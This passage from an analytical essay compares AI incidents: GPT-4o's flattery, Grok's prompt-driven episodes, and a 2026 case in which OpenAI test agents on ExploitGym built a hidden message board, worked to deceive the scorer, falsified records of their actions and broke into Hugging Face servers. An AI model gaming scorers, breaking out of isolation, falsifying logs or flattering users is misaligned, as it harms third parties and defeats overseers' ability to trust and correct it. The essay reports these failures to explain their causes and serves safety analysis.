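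OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt, then restored the previous version of the model a few days after the release. In a post-mortem in early May, it traced the flattery to a combination of training changes. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

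Here the symptom pointed to the right kind of cause. The flattery was fluent and appeared with many users and on many subjects, as one would expect of a learned disposition. Restoring the old model served as an experiment, because it changed the weights and the behaviour stopped. But it reversed every change in the update at once, so it could not show which one was responsible. OpenAI described its account of how the changes combined as an early assessment, and published no test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

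It was also impossible to tell from the flattery alone whether anyone had intended it, because a company could have released the same model either by setting out to flatter its users or by rewarding popular answers without checking for flattery. According to OpenAI, its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. It has since added a test for flattery that can block a release, which addresses the organisation's decisions as much as the model's behaviour.

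### Grok's two episodes

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to treat the claims as real. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Many people had assumed that the model had absorbed Musk's opinions. xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor the bot around the clock.

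The timing of Grok's statements was better evidence of their cause than the opinions they expressed. A view acquired in training would appear mainly when the subject came up, but this one appeared overnight and whatever the subject, as one would expect from a misplaced instruction. Grok's own explanation was close to xAI's, but one roughly correct explanation does not make such statements reliable. xAI never named the person responsible, and outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised.

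The incident is hard to classify. Grok followed its prompt, so the model had no obvious fault. If xAI's account is true, the closest label is adversarial induction, because someone designed the input to produce the response, although that person was apparently inside the company.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". On 12 July, xAI explained that a code change had given Grok old instructions for 16 hours, which told it not to fear offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Staff had identified the instructions responsible by removing instructions and testing the bot again, and they took out the old code. Before this explanation, retraining had seemed a likely cause because Musk had announced an improved Grok a few days before the incident. Others had blamed a line in the newly published system prompt that told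 Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI had deleted that line.

This is stronger evidence than a plausible story, because it shows that the instructions made a difference. xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but that does not follow. The lines it named do not mention Hitler, so something in the model turned an instruction to match a post's tone into praise for him. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Giving the same instructions and posts to other models would have shown how much of the failure was specific to Grok.

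### Changing explanations of the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into some of its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an unknown attacker using a system of autonomous agents that ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The company had reported the case to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The natural interpretation was that a criminal had used the agents as tools. From more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face could tell what the agents had done to its systems, but not who had started them or why.

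On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, made the news sound more sinister.

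Two detailed accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within six weeks, the explanation for the same damage to Hugging Face's servers had changed from an outside criminal to a single-minded search for solutions, and then to a joint effort to fool a scorer.

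### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it from 7 July. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software, and some discovered that they could leave one another messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

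Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They did not trust this shortcut, because the published paper on ExploitGym describes a scorer that also checks how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the shortcut would have worked. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Their search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face, where they reached production servers and copied some private data.

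The agents' written reasoning rules out the most innocent explanation, that they misunderstood the task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents wrote such statements before or while they acted.

Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though a few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. An automated scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some noted that they had no user to tell, so the lack of an obvious channel may be part of the reason.

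### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness does not allow an agent to reach the flag. Nobody intended this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

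(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The hacking theme seems to have mattered less. In Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, one of the three investigators points to an earlier biology training task that depended on a missing resource, where an agent also broke out of its restrictions. Cotra adds that a task about real software may have made agents more likely to look for help online, which is how they found the board.

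The impossible tasks explain why so many agents got stuck, but they were not enough by themselves to make an agent join the board. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 would have faced an impossible one. Even if every agent on the board was among those 6,000, only a fifth of them joined. Many of the others may have run out of time, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. An agent could also have stopped and reported that the task was impossible, though it would then have failed the test.

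### A disposition reinforced in training

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the computers the agents ran on had both become more common over the runs that led to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

Two examples in OpenAI's technical report show how this could happen. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there, and training rewarded that too. Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat in the same way. OpenAI believes the improvised message boards had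 a similar origin. It had trained models to work together through an approved tool, and some carried the habit over to settings where they should have worked alone.

This is good evidence of a learned disposition, but it is not experimental evidence. A tendency that grows during training may not have caused the attack, and OpenAI had no comparison model trained without the bad rewards. OpenAI also used what it had learned from the attack to refine its monitoring of old training runs, which helps to find similar behaviour but can introduce hindsight bias. The best evidence would come from running the research model again on solvable tasks, and on impossible ones unrelated to hacking. Cotra says the investigators could not do this because OpenAI had shut the model down, which was a sensible precaution.

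The disposition is also hard to describe exactly. "Passing tests by any means" is too strong, given the refusals and the veto. It also leaves out the agents that risked their own scores on experiments that could help only the other agents. Some of these wrote of helping their peers or the "collective", but many already believed that the scorer would fail them because they had seen the flag, so their willingness to risk their scores is weak evidence of altruism.

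### Weak isolation and missing safeguards

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, a team inside the company noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the shared service as a message board, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the board, and resumed testing three days after the crash. The agents had a new board within about a day. This fits the HFACS category for a supervisor's failure to correct a known problem.

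OpenAI had also run the test without protections that it uses elsewhere. It estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An analyst using Leveson's method could recommend this monitoring, and proper isolation of each agent, without determining why the agents behaved as they did.

Poor isolation explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they tried to get out. In a later experiment relevant to that question, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary system prompt and surrounding software. This result resembles those of the shutdown experiments and might suggest that the agents had merely lacked a rule.

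ExploitGym's instructions already told the models to use only the specified weakness, and the models discussed at length how to get around that restriction. The ordinary prompt more likely restrained a tendency than supplied missing information. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and does not name the model it tested, so the hundredfold figure may not hold for the research model.

### The influence of other agents

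Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share passed 90 per cent within hours of one agent finding a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Other agents advertised this new opportunity, which can explain the timing of the increase better than training can, since nobody retrained the model in those hours.

Some agents' reasoning shows that other agents influenced them. One stopped because of what it called unauthorised harm, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a deadline. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Srinivasan's experiments, each member of a team left safety to the others. Agents on the message board also adopted aims that nobody had given them.

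The 90 per cent participation rate overstates the effect of peer pressure. Most agents on the board were already looking for a way to cheat when they found it, so they were not a random sample. Nearly all of them also ran on the same model with similar instructions, so their choices were not independent.

These explanations are largely compatible. A disposition to work around limits is the hardest to leave out, because the agents wrote that the attack was off limits and carried on. Impossible tasks triggered the disposition, the shared service gave the agents a way to act on it, and the message board turned separate attempts at cheating into a campaign. OpenAI's technical report calls this "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The full combination may have been rare, but the behaviour was not, since agents had built message boards and reached the internet on different tasks in May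 and did so again after the clean-up in July.

### What the investigators could check

The case for a trained disposition depends more on OpenAI's own account than readers might expect, given that outsiders investigated. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. The investigators took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They say they were aware that their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

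The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it made errors that the investigators noticed only later. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. The transcripts were not wholly reliable either, since at least 96 contained commands that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

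These limits affect the evidence on motive. The automated readers examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When they had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for solutions, but the two motives overlap too much to tell from this evidence which was the main one.

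The choice of transcripts mattered even more. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and these contained only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Before the third visit, the company searched instead for any contact with the board, and the resulting set covered more than 90 per cent. The investigators discovered the large joint projects to deceive the scorer and the falsified commands only after that. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have described the hacking but missed much of its purpose.

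### The incidents compared

The table codes each incident on four questions that a single label conflates. "None needed" means that the failure can be explained without any unusual tendency in the model, and "probably" marks an inference that no published test supports. The disposition column is the least certain. First impressions were also most wrong about disposition, since people suspected bad intentions behind the Claude bugs and retrained opinions behind both Grok episodes.

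| Incident | Immediate mechanism | Standing disposition | Upstream cause | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gibberish, 2024 | Faulty routine produced wrong tokens | None needed | Software change with a bug | Requests on certain chip configurations |
| Claude routing error, 2025 | Unsuitable server handled the request | None needed | Routing bug, made worse by a change in load balancing | The route a request happened to take |
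| Claude stray characters, 2025 | Servers gave unlikely tokens high scores | None needed | Misconfigured servers | Requests to an affected server |
| Claude compiler fault, 2025 | Software picked the wrong set of likely tokens | None needed | Old compiler bug, exposed by new code | Certain batch sizes and settings |
| Claude Code decline, 2026 | Less reasoning, missing context and forced brevity | None needed | Three product changes | Ordinary use; for the context bug, resuming an idle session |
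| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Normal sampling | Flattering users | Reward from user ratings, with no release test for flattery | Ordinary conversation |
| Grok on South Africa, 2025 | Normal sampling | None needed beyond obeying the prompt | No effective review of prompt changes | Unauthorised instruction |
| Grok on Hitler, 2025 | Normal sampling | Probably excessive readiness to match users' tone | Code change that restored old instructions | Extremist or provocative posts |
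| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Normal sampling over very long runs | Working around limits to pass tests, and probably helping other agents | Rewarded workarounds in training, broken tasks, weak isolation and missing safeguards | Getting stuck, then messages from other agents |
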